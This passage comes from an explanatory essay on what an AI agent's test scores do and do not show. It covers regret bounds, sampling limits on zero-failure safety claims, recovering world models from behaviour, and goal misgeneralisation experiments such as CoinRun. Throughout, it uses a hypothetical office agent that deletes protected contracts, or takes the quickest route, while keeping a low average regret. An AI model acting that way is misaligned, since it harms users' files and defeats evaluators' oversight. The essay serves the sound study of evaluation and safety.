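| Half | 4% | 12% | no limit |
| One in ten | 20% | 60% | no limit |
| One in a hundred | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The ten risky errands belong in the bottom row. Even if the evaluator counts a deletion as complete failure, which gives a relative margin of 1, an average regret of 0.02 is consistent with the agent deleting the files every time. To limit the average probability of deletion on those errands to 10 per cent, the evaluator would need an average regret of 0.001 or less. If the ten errands instead had half of the total weight, an average regret of 0.02 would limit that probability to 4 per cent.

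An agent can also have a low average regret if it treats every case the same. Suppose the agent must decide whether to keep a file in each of the 1,000 errands, and "keep" is the right answer in 990 of them. An agent that always answers "keep" has an average regret of at most 0.01 without opening any files, but it is wrong in the other ten cases. Nayebi excludes such lopsided tests by requiring each answer to be clearly right in a fair share of cases, because the paper's aim is to show that capable agents must be able to predict their environments.

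### Errands with many steps

Most errands involve a sequence of choices, and a bad choice early on may only lower the score much later. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result, now known as the performance difference lemma, that divides the difference between two policies' returns among individual actions. Comparing the agent's policy $\pi$ with the best possible policy gives

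$$V^*(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big)\right].$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected return from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest expected return after taking action $a$ there. Their difference is the loss from taking $a$ instead of the best action, if the agent acts perfectly afterwards. By the lemma, the agent's total shortfall is the discounted sum of these losses along the path it actually takes.

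The proof works by cancellation. On average, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ equals the reward at this step plus $\gamma$ times $V^*$ at the next state. The loss at each step therefore ends by subtracting the discounted $V^*$ of the next state, and the loss at the following step starts by adding it back. Once these terms cancel, what remains is $V^*$ at the start minus the discounted rewards that the agent collected. (*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) writes this out for ordinary returns; Kakade and Langford multiply theirs by $1-\gamma$.)

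The lemma also holds without discounting for tasks with a fixed number of steps, and *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) gives this version. Suppose the best policy completes an errand with probability 0.9. Early on, the agent opens the wrong folder 20 per cent of the time, which lowers its best remaining chance of success by 0.1. Later, a warning appears in half of its runs, and the agent ignores it 10 per cent of the time, which lowers that chance by 0.4. On average, opening the wrong folder reduces the probability of success by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and ignoring the warning reduces it by 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.02. The agent therefore completes the errand with probability 0.86, and its normalised regret is 0.04 / 0.9, or about 0.044.

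None of the losses is negative, so no single loss can exceed the total. But how tightly the total limits a particular choice also depends on how often the agent faces that choice. If the warning appeared in one run in a hundred, an agent that ignored it every time would lower its chance of success by only 0.004.

Kakade and Langford were interested in this because it slows learning. An agent's average return hardly changes when it improves its behaviour in states it rarely visits, but it may need those improvements to come close to the best possible return. In one of their simulations, an agent learns in a world with two states. As it learns to stay in one, the share of time it spends in the other falls from 20 per cent to as little as one step in ten million, and its average reward plateaus for a very long time.

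The sum also covers only the states that the agent reaches by its own choices. An office agent that hands every full drive to a colleague may score well, but its score contains no information about what it would do if the colleague were away. Kakade and Langford calculate how much protection a good average gives when the agent starts from different states. Suppose the best available change of action would gain less than $\varepsilon$ on average over the states the agent visits. From the new starting states, its shortfall is then at most

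$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \times \text{the largest mismatch ratio},$$

where the mismatch ratio for a state is how often the best policy would visit it from the new starting states, divided by how often the agent visited it from the old ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest ratio of 20, the multiplier is 2,000, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001 guarantees only that the shortfall is below 0.2, on a scale where the best possible score is 1. If the best policy needs a state that the agent never visited, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

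### Choices that the score does not register

When two actions lead to the same score, the margin is zero, and the agent has no regret whichever one it takes. This is common when an evaluator scores tasks only on completion. Agarwal, Jiang and Kakade (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe a yes-or-no reward as the natural one for such tasks. They give the example of whether a travel assistant booked the trip, and add that a designer could refine the reward using the price or quality of the booking.

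If the evaluator rewards the office agent only for clearing the drive, with no discount for time, an agent that always deletes the contracts and one that never does can both have an average regret of 0. Testing more errands would not help, because the agent could score perfectly on those too, whatever it did with the files.

Discounting makes the problem worse in the earlier drive-clearing example, where it causes careful archiving to score lower than deletion, with a relative margin of 0.096. If the agent has a regret of 0.02 on this errand, the formula implies that it archives the files about 21 per cent of the time and deletes them about 79 per cent of the time. A regret of 0 would mean that it always deletes them, so a good score on this errand is direct evidence of the behaviour that the user wanted to prevent.

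A small penalty for deletion doesn't help much either. If losing the contracts lowers the score on an undiscounted errand by 1 per cent, the relative margin is 0.01, and an agent with a regret of 0.02 on that errand could still delete them every time.

The agent's choice then depends on something other than the score, such as a habit from training, the order in which its tools are listed, or another aim that rarely conflicts with the one it is scored on. To find out what the agent chooses, the evaluator has to change the scoring rule or record the choice separately, for example by comparing the list of protected files before and after each errand.

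Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine the results of trials, advises them to check a statement such as "no serious adverse effects were seen" by asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the office's logs record only whether the agent finished, the absence of reported deletions is weak evidence that there weren't any.

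### Agents that do not know their goal

A goal-blind agent has to behave in the same way whatever its goal is, and this makes its average score much easier to interpret. For a fixed policy, the expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state:

$$V^\pi(R) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, R(s),$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$, with later visits discounted. Since a goal-blind agent's visits don't depend on the goal, averaging over goals changes only the rewards. Its average return over all the goals is therefore equal to its return on a single reward function, the average one.

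In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) use this identity to choose a policy when they are unsure what an expert is trying to achieve. They use the expert's behaviour to calculate a probability for each possible reward function, and show that the policy with the highest expected return is the best policy for the mean reward function. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adapts this result for a method that trains a model to infer rewards from behaviour.

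Suppose a goal-blind agent finds a full drive, and its goal is equally likely to be protecting the old files or removing them. It scores 1 if it does what the goal requires and 0 otherwise. If it keeps the files with probability $k$, it scores $k$ on the first goal and $1-k$ on the second, so its average is 0.5 for every value of $k$. The average reward function gives 0.5 to both actions, so the margin is zero, even though each goal on its own has the largest possible margin.

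If the errand were to protect the files 70 per cent of the time and to remove them the other 30 per cent, the average reward would be 0.7 for keeping them and 0.3 for removing them. An agent that keeps the files a fraction $k$ of the time would then score $0.3 + 0.4k$ on average, so the evaluator could work out $k$ from the score. A score of 0.7 would mean that the agent always keeps the files, even when it should remove them.

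The identity doesn't apply to a goal-conditioned agent, because its visits change with the goal it is given. Such an agent can score 1 on both goals. In the equal-weights example, any average above 0.5 therefore shows that the agent is responding to the goal in some way.

### No free lunch

The two-goal example is a very small case of the no-free-lunch theorems, which *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves for search algorithms. A search algorithm looks for a good option by examining one at a time and using the values it has seen to decide where to look next. The paper considers every possible way of assigning values to a finite set of options, and gives each assignment equal weight. On average, all algorithms that never examine the same option twice perform equally well, including one that chooses at random. This is because, whatever values an algorithm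 has seen, the assignments that match them give every possible value to the next option equally often, so the values it has seen don't help it decide where to look next.

For example, suppose the office agent has to find a missing file that is equally likely to be in any of four folders. Whatever order it searches in, it opens 2.5 folders on average. But if the file is in one folder 70 per cent of the time and in each of the others 10 per cent, an agent that starts with the likeliest folder opens 1.6 on average, and one that leaves it until last opens 3.4.

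*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Igel and Toussaint, 2003) shows that all algorithms perform equally well on average exactly when any two problems that contain the same values in a different arrangement are equally likely. The four equally likely folders meet this condition, as do the two equally likely goals for the full drive. Real collections of problems rarely do, because similar options usually have similar values. Igel and Toussaint show that the condition fails even if the only problems ruled out are those with the largest possible jump in value between neighbouring options.

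The theorems therefore don't imply that a good average is meaningless or that no agent can be better than another at office work. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes that the theorems are not a reason to treat all problems as equally likely, and that this assumption is a tool for proving results about other distributions. He expresses an algorithm's performance as a sum over problems, where each term multiplies a factor that depends only on the algorithm by the probability of the problem. An algorithm does well if it suits the problems that are likely to come up. But he adds that knowing real problems aren't all equally likely isn't enough to determine which algorithm suits them.

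Cross-validation is the standard practice of choosing whichever method did best on data it wasn't trained on. Wolpert showed that, averaged over all possible problems, choosing the method that did worst works just as well on new data. Hardly anyone would choose that way, so people evidently assume that the problems they have seen resemble the ones they haven't. An evaluator who prefers the agent with the better test record makes the same assumption. If the evaluator draws the test errands at random from the office's work, the assumption is justified for further errands drawn in the same way.

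### Sampling error

So far, we have treated 0.02 as the exact average regret over the errands. If the 1,000 errands are a random sample of a much larger workload, the average over the whole workload could be higher. If the sample contained 20 outright failures and no other shortfalls, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Using that figure in Markov's inequality raises the upper limit on the share of errands with a regret of 0.5 or more from 4 per cent to nearly 6 per cent.

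Sampling error matters most for failures that never occurred in the test. Suppose the evaluator did record every protected file, and the agent didn't delete any of them in 1,000 errands. If the true rate of such failures is $f$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent draws is $(1-f)^n$. The rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent is

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if an agent completes n independent errands without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. For 1,000 errands, that limit is 0.3 per cent. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the exact formula behind this approximation to reinforcement-learning agents and finds that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show, at 90 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 5 per cent.

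Detecting rarer failures requires far more tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers from language models. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand would have a 73.1 per cent chance of a perfect record on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would take about 3,000 prompts, more than any of the eight sets contains. The largest has 2,100, and a perfect record on it puts an upper limit of 0.14 per cent on the rate of harmful answers.

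The office agent's limit of 0.3 per cent is an average over all kinds of errand, and the risky errands make up only one per cent of the work. If every deletion happens on a risky errand, an overall rate of 0.3 per cent means that the agent deletes protected files on 30 per cent of the risky errands.

The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were above 0.3 per cent, a perfect record would occur less than one time in twenty. It is easily misread to mean that the rate is probably 0.3 per cent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such a limit as a cautious estimate can backfire in later predictions or decisions. It recommends combining the data with what is already known about the event and using the full range of probable rates. The result then depends on the starting assumptions. An evaluator who initially considers every rate equally likely would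 expect a rate of about 0.1 per cent after 1,000 clean errands, while another common "uninformative" starting point gives half that.

The formula assumes that the evaluator decided on the number of tests in advance. An evaluator who checks the results during testing and stops when they look good enough needs a limit that holds at every stage. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) provides such a limit on the probability that the next input will cause a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The evaluator updates the limit as results come in and can stop testing once it falls below a chosen threshold. This method also assumes that the test inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

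If the draws aren't independent, the evaluator has less evidence than the number of tests suggests. Suppose the 1,000 clean runs consist of 50 errands repeated 20 times each, and the agent always gets the same result on the same errand. The evaluator then has only 50 draws, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 5.8 per cent instead of 0.3. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds this kind of problem in zero or near-zero results published by AI developers. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task. An Anthropic result was a count of tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and a result for Google's Gemini allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task. None of these counts can be used directly in a formula for independent trials. If the developer doesn't give the number of trials or explain its rounding, a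 published "0%" may not even mean that there were no failures.

The limit can also fail because the agent's work changes. If risky errands rise from 1 per cent of the work to 10 per cent, a deletion rate of 0.3 per cent could become 3 per cent, even though the agent behaves as before. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies statistical guarantees about whether an agent can complete a dangerous task within a given number of attempts. It considers their main potential misuse to be quoting them as unconditional. The guarantees depend on assumptions about how the test relates to actual use, and audits do not check those assumptions.

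The 0.3 per cent doesn't apply to Friday's errand, because that errand isn't a random draw from the office's work. If the ten risky errands were independent draws from errands of that kind, seeing no deletions in them would only put an upper limit of 26 per cent on the deletion rate. Lowering that limit below 1 per cent would take 299 different risky errands with no deletions.

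## Inferring what the agent knows about its environment

Low regret on the right set of goals supports a strong conclusion about what an agent has learned, even though an average regret of 0.02 doesn't settle what the agent will do on Friday. Richens and colleagues prove that any agent that does well enough at enough multi-step goals must have an accurate world model, meaning an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. An evaluator can work out this model from the agent's choices alone.

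### Reading a probability from a series of choices

Suppose the booking system accepts half of the office agent's short-notice requests for a meeting room. To find out whether the agent has learned this figure, the evaluator offers it a bet. The agent must press a green or a blue button and then make 25 such requests, cancelling any booking before making the next request. It succeeds if it presses green and the system accepts at most $k$ requests, or if it presses blue and the system accepts more than $k$.

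The evaluator repeats the offer for each value of $k$. When $k$ is 0, blue is almost certain to win, and when $k$ is 25, green can't lose. A good agent switches from blue to green when $k$ is close to the median number of acceptances. Dividing the switching point by 25 gives an estimate of the probability of acceptance.

In this example, the chance of at most 11 acceptances is 0.345, and the chance of more is 0.655. An agent that pressed green at $k = 11$ would have a regret of at least 0.47, so an agent whose regret never exceeds 0.04 must press blue there. At 12 the two buttons are equally good, and at 13 it must press green. It switches at 12 or 13, so the estimate is 0.48 or 0.52. Even an agent with a regret of 0.5 on these bets would have to switch somewhere between 11 and 14, which keeps the estimate between 0.44 and 0.56.

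Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues generalises this. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its probabilities never change, and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state and doesn't choose at random. Its regret is at most $\delta$ on every goal up to depth $n$, where depth is the number of subgoals that the agent must complete in sequence. If the true probability of a transition is $p$ and the estimate recovered from the agent's choices is $\hat p$, then

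$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Each booking request counts as two subgoals, making the request and getting the specified outcome, and the button press adds one more. The bet on 25 requests therefore has a depth of 51. With $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.04$, the error is at most $\sqrt{0.5/48}$, or about 0.10. The actual error in the example is 0.02. The bound is higher because the proof relies on a general inequality that is loose in most cases. The proof uses only a small family of these either-or goals for each transition, so the evaluator doesn't have to test every possible goal.

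The probabilities of rare outcomes are harder to infer from an agent's choices. Suppose that restoring a file from the recycle bin fails one time in 100. The chance of no failures in 25 attempts is 78 per cent, so a perfect agent always bets on "at most $k$ failures", whatever the value of $k$. An agent that believes restoring never fails makes the same choices. The two agents would choose differently only if the bet covered at least 69 attempts. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with some regret, or with a limited goal depth, need not have learned such unlikely transitions.

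Irreversible outcomes don't fit the theorem either. If the agent destroys the only copy of the contracts, it can't return to a state where they exist, so the environment violates the condition that every state is reachable from every other. The agent also can't make 25 attempts. An evaluator could get around this by using a copy of the drive and resetting it after each attempt.

### Goals that end after one step

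The theorem requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also consider agents that are optimal at immediate goals, which the agent must reach with its next action. Their Theorem 2 shows that we can't infer any bounds on the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices.

For an immediate goal, the agent only has to know which action is most likely to reach it. Suppose it has one click to find an invoice, and can either search or browse. Searching is the right choice whether the chances of success are 0.9 for searching and 0.6 for browsing, or 0.2 and 0.1, so the choice doesn't reveal the probabilities. The proof uses an even simpler case, in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities of the outcomes. The booking bet avoids this problem because the right button depends on the size of the probability.

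An evaluator who tests an agent only on one-step tasks therefore can't use this argument to show that the agent has a world model, even if its average performance is high. The agent may still have one, since the theorem shows only that it could perform well on these tasks without one.

### Recovering models in experiments

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount. Every agent failed some goals completely at every depth tested, so its worst-case regret was 1, and Theorem 1 guarantees nothing at that level of regret.

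The method worked anyway. With goals up to depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least training to 0.034 for those with the most. The error also fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals with low average regret, at about the rate the theorem gives for worst-case regret.

For the best-trained agents, increasing the depth from 50 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.034 to 0.031. Estimates made directly from the agents' own experience should have roughly the same error. In 10,000 steps, the agents tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and a frequency of 0.2 estimated from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03. The method therefore seems to have recovered nearly everything the agents had learned.

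However, Richens and colleagues had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model from the behavior of an agent that has one, but not that other kinds of agents form one.

In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) looked for world models in agents that learn only how much return to expect from each action and aren't trained to predict the next state. Their method requires these expected returns as well as the agent's policy and reward functions, so it isn't purely behavioural. It starts with a candidate world model and adjusts it until the returns the agent expects are consistent with one another.

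One goal often leaves several models possible. In a maze with a single exit, the expected return from a square depends only on its distance from the exit, so it can't be used to tell which of two equally distant squares a move leads to. Adding a second exit usually makes it possible to tell them apart. In a simulated building with four rooms, Letcher and colleagues recovered the model almost perfectly from one goal when each move always had the same result. They needed 4 goals when wind sometimes blew the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported at random. They also found a rank correlation of 0.98 between an agent's performance and the accuracy of the model recovered from that agent.

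### Random choices and average regret

Many agents choose partly at random, which Theorem 1 excludes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to these agents, provided that their regret is below one half on every goal. The condition is needed because an agent that picked a button by tossing a coin could win the booking bet half the time, whatever the probability of acceptance. No agent can win with a probability above 1, so the coin-tossing agent's regret would never exceed 0.5, yet its choices would contain no information about the probability of acceptance. With 25 attempts, an acceptance probability of 0.5 and a regret of 0.04, Cifuentes's limit on the error is about 0.18, compared with 0.10 for an agent that doesn't choose at random.

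Nayebi also allows random choices, and requires only that average regret is low. The average covers every transition and every value of $k$, with equal weights. Instead of looking for a single switching point, the evaluator adds up the agent's probabilities of pressing blue over all values of $k$, subtracts one half and divides by the number of attempts $N$. If the average regret is $\bar\delta$, the average error over all transitions is at most

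$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{\bar\delta}{c} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\right), \qquad t = \sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}}, \quad c = \frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is any cut-off the evaluator chooses between 0 and 0.5, and a bet is close if its chance of success is within $\gamma$ of one half. The first term allows for mistakes on close bets, which add little to the agent's regret. The second limits mistakes on clear bets, using the relation between regret and margin from the previous section. With $\gamma = 0.3$, $t$ is 2 and $c$ is 0.75. For 2,500 attempts and an average regret of 0.04, the three terms are 0.040, 0.053 and about 0.001, so the average error is at most 0.095.

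More attempts reduce the first term but not the second. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. An agent could be completely wrong about 80 of them and perfect on the rest, and still have an average regret of 0.04, however many attempts each bet covered. A low average therefore doesn't show that the agent is right about any particular combination.

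The theorem doesn't apply to the office agent's 0.02, because that average comes from errands like filing invoices, and hardly any of them require the agent to know how often something will happen. To apply the theorem, the evaluator would have to test the agent on the theorem's bets.

However much the agent is tested, the recovered model also covers only what is likely to happen after each action, not what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a server loses half of the files that the agent saves, whichever of two folders it uses. The server might have bad days on which it loses files in both folders, or exactly one folder might fail each day. When the agent loses a file in one folder, using the other would have saved it only if the second explanation is right. Both explanations give the same transition probabilities, so Nayebi concludes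 that the recovered model can't generally answer such questions.

### Certifying one transition at a time

Real agents are unlikely to have low regret on every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that are not optimal, don't choose at random, and respond only to the current state and their goal. It proves that for any regret limit below 1, such an agent exceeds the limit on some sufficiently deep goal.

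The proof takes a goal at which the agent falls short and requires the agent to achieve it repeatedly, returning to the starting state each time. If the agent's success rate on the goal is 98 per cent of the best possible, its rate for 35 successes in a row is 49 per cent of the best possible, and for 114 in a row it is less than 10 per cent. This complicates the use of Theorem 1, whose error limit shrinks with depth only if regret stays low enough. Deeper goals give the evaluator more attempts to learn from, but they also tend to increase the agent's worst-case regret.

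Lu and colleagues therefore certify single transitions. They offer the agent a choice between exactly $r$ successes in $N$ attempts and exactly $r+1$, for each value of $r$. Each choice implies an upper or lower limit on the true probability, if the agent's regret on these goals is at most $\delta$. When the true probability satisfies all these limits and the agent has a switching point, they certify the transition. The error in the estimate is then at most

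$$\frac{1}{2(N+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p).$$

With 25 attempts, $\delta = 0.04$ and $p = 0.5$, this is 0.021 + 0.011, or about 0.03.

This check requires the evaluator to know the true probability, for example from a simulator or past records, so it can't reveal how an unfamiliar environment works. It can show whether the agent's choices fit what the evaluator already knows, which may be all an office needs. If the IT department knows how often the recycle bin fails to restore a file, it can check whether the agent has learned this before trusting it with a full drive.

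The table compares the limits on the error for a true probability of 0.5 and a regret of 0.04. For Nayebi's theorem, it uses the most favourable value of $\gamma$, and the limit applies to the average error over all transitions.

| Result | Can the agent choose at random? | Where regret must be low | 25 attempts | 2,500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | No | Every goal up to the tested depth | 0.10 | 0.010 |
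| Cifuentes | Yes | Every goal up to the tested depth | 0.18 | 0.013 |
| Nayebi | Yes | On average over the bets | 0.50 | 0.095 |
| Lu and colleagues | No | The goals for one transition | 0.03 | 0.011 |

Relying on average regret makes the guarantee much less precise. With 25 attempts, Nayebi's limit is no better than guessing 0.5 for every probability. Some of this loss of precision comes from the proof, which Nayebi says uses a deliberately general inequality that can be loose when there are few attempts. The experiment by Richens and colleagues suggests that recovering the probabilities from an agent with low average regret can work much better in practice than the guarantee implies.

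Lu and colleagues tested certification in a maze with 625 squares. They placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent consistently found a nearly optimal route to the key and then the door, but it often got stuck in loops when its task was to write on the paper. The agent planned with an explicit model, as in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, so the result shows that certification picked out the accurate parts of that model.

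They make no claim about transitions that fail certification, because the agent may have a good model and plan badly with it. They also prove that the agent's behaviour alone can't show whether it has a bad model or plans badly. If the agent does poorly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would be good.

### Agents that cannot see everything

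The office agent sees only a screen, not the whole office. For example, a colleague may have a second copy of the contracts, and the screen would look the same either way. The agent's bets then reflect a mixture of the possible hidden situations, and different mixtures can lead to the same bets.

Nayebi shows that this can happen even if the agent bets perfectly. The agent should bet that there is a second copy whether the chance of one is 0.6 or 0.9. Asking more yes-or-no questions about what it will see doesn't necessarily help. Nayebi's solution is to have the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers betting on the event to a lottery with a 0.7 chance, but not to one with a 0.8 chance, it presumably puts the probability of a second copy between 0.7 and 0.8.

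With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of $\bar\delta$, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most $2\bar\delta + 1/(4K^2)$. For 10 lotteries and an average regret of 0.02, this bound is 0.0425, so the typical error is at most about 0.2. Adding lotteries would barely lower the bound, because 0.04 of it comes from the regret. With 20 lotteries and an average regret of 0.001, the typical error is at most about 0.05.

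When the screen doesn't show everything, the agent also has to remember what it has seen. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work in several environments without being told which one they are in. Suppose two offices have identical screens, but the "clear" button moves files to a backup in the first office and erases them in the second. An agent that has to free up space and keep the files should press the button only in the first office. If its memory were the same in both offices when it reached that screen, it would behave the same way in both and do badly in at least one.

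They turn this into a lower limit on how much the contents of memory must differ, measured by total variation distance. The distance is 0 if the two distributions of memory contents are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most that the agent's return falls short of the best possible, over all goals and environments. Let $\rho$ be the minimum chance that a nearly optimal agent reaches the screen, $g$ the difference in value between right and wrong actions there, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ the steps it takes to get there in each office. The distance is then at least

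$$1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_1} g} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_2} g},$$

where $\gamma$ is now the discount factor. If the agent always reaches the screen after 10 steps, with $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $g = 0.5$, the distance is at least 0.91. If the right action is better by only 0.04, the formula guarantees nothing, because the agent can afford to get the choice wrong. This theorem requires a small shortfall in every environment and for every goal. Nayebi proves a similar result for average regret, but it only rules out confusing situations that come up often enough in the test and call for clearly different bets.

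Yamin and colleagues tested their result in a small grid world where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent knows whether its destination is up or down, but in half of the episodes the controls for up and down are swapped. A network without memory succeeded in only 19 per cent of episodes, less than the 50 per cent it could have reached by always committing to one direction. Three networks with memory succeeded in 75 to 88 per cent.

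The researchers then tried to predict from each network's internal activity whether the controls were swapped. At the first visit to the fork, their predictions were no better than chance, since nothing in the corridor shows whether the controls are swapped. At later visits, after the agent had tried one of the directions, they were right at least 97 per cent of the time for the networks with memory and 50 per cent for the one without. None of the networks with memory succeeded reliably enough to meet the theorem's condition of near-optimal performance everywhere, so the experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it.

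An agent can remember which environment it is in without having a full model of it. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model of what each action does next can be worked out from the agent's memory under a stronger condition. The memory must contain enough information to predict the value of each action for a range of goals that test one step at a time. In the grid world, using one network's memory reduced the error in predicting the next state at the fork from 46 to 17 per cent. Using the activity of the network without memory didn't reduce it.

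### What the recovered model leaves open

In all these tests, the evaluator chooses the goal and the agent responds to it. Richens and colleagues contrast their method, which infers the environment when the goal is known, with methods that infer an agent's goal from its behaviour in a known environment. Their method can't show what the agent would pursue if nobody gave it a goal.

The recovered model doesn't show what the agent's aims are either. Letcher and colleagues trained some agents to reach particular positions in a simulation of a car on a hill and others to reach particular speeds, and the models they recovered from the two groups were nearly identical. With a simulated robot arm, they recovered a model from an agent trained only to reach positions, then used it to train new policies that reached particular speeds almost as well as possible. So an agent can have knowledge that would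 serve aims nobody has tested, although in this case the researchers used that knowledge, not the agent.

The theorems also don't show whether the agent uses its model to plan. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy contains a model, but make no claim about its use or about what the agent knows in a deeper sense. An agent could, for example, choose its actions from a huge table that lists the right button for every bet. An evaluator could recover accurate probabilities from the table, since it contains the same information as a model, but the agent could look up an answer without predicting what will happen. A real agent could work this way on familiar tasks and plan on others.

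An agent's choices can also make it look more ignorant than it is. It may have learned a good model of its environment but choose badly because it plans badly. Richens and colleagues note that researchers might still find the knowledge by examining the agent's internal activity.

Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent distinguishes between two situations if no goal depends on the difference. An agent can do very well on invoices and room bookings without having learned whether a deleted contract can be recovered.

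Before Friday, the evaluator could use a resettable copy of the drive to find out whether the agent knows that deleting the contracts destroys them. If it doesn't know, it might delete them by mistake, and a clearer instruction could prevent this. If it does know, it may use that knowledge to protect the contracts or delete them anyway because that is the quickest way to clear the drive, and in either case it would make the same bets about what deletion does.

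## Testing whether the agent pursues the goal it was scored on

Suppose the evaluator finds that the office agent knows exactly what deletion does. Its record still fits at least two aims. It may be trying to do each errand as instructed or to finish it by the quickest route. In 990 of the 1,000 errands, the quickest route is also a correct one, so both aims lead to the same behaviour. In the other ten, an agent that always takes the quickest route deletes protected files and scores zero, but its average regret could still be 0.02.

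Here, an agent's aim is the goal its choices appear to serve, whatever happens inside it. A distinguishing case is one where two possible aims would lead the agent to act differently. Of the 1,000 errands, only the ten risky ones are distinguishing cases for these two aims. Running another 10,000 errands like the other 990 would make the average more precise but wouldn't help the evaluator tell the two aims apart.

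### An agent that ran past the coin

The best-known demonstration of this problem uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right end, next to a wall.

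After the agent had learned to reach the coin reliably, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. Getting the coin and going right had required the same actions throughout training, so the agent's good training score was compatible with either goal.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. It occurs when an agent in a new situation keeps its abilities but earns a low reward because it appears to pursue a goal other than the one it was trained on. If the agent had started falling into pits when the coin moved, that would have been a capability failure. The goal the agent appears to pursue is called a proxy goal if, in training, pursuing it leads to much the same behaviour as pursuing the intended goal.

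Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it, so the researchers estimated how often the agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. The trained agent missed it a little less often. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, also found a small advantage of this kind, and suggests that the agent may have been good at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck, rather than attracted to the coin.

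When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level, and reported that this was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The 2023 follow-up trained a different kind of agent on the original levels, then let it continue learning in levels where the coin had been moved. That agent learned to collect the coin even though it received no reward information in the new levels.

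Moving the coin doesn't distinguish the goal "go right" from "go to the wall at the end", because both still lead to the same actions. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, which fits "go right". But the critic, the part of the agent's network that estimated future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those estimates. The critic and the part of the agent that chose its actions had learned different proxies.

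In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Its training had not shown whether colour or shape mattered. An agent can also learn to pursue a proxy that doesn't match the goal perfectly. One agent, rewarded for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, learned to collect every key it could find. It kept doing this when there were twice as many keys as chests, even though half of the keys were useless.

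Goal misgeneralisation also occurs outside reinforcement learning. The LessWrong post *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?* describes how Gopher, a DeepMind language model, generated redundant questions after being given a few examples of how to evaluate expressions.

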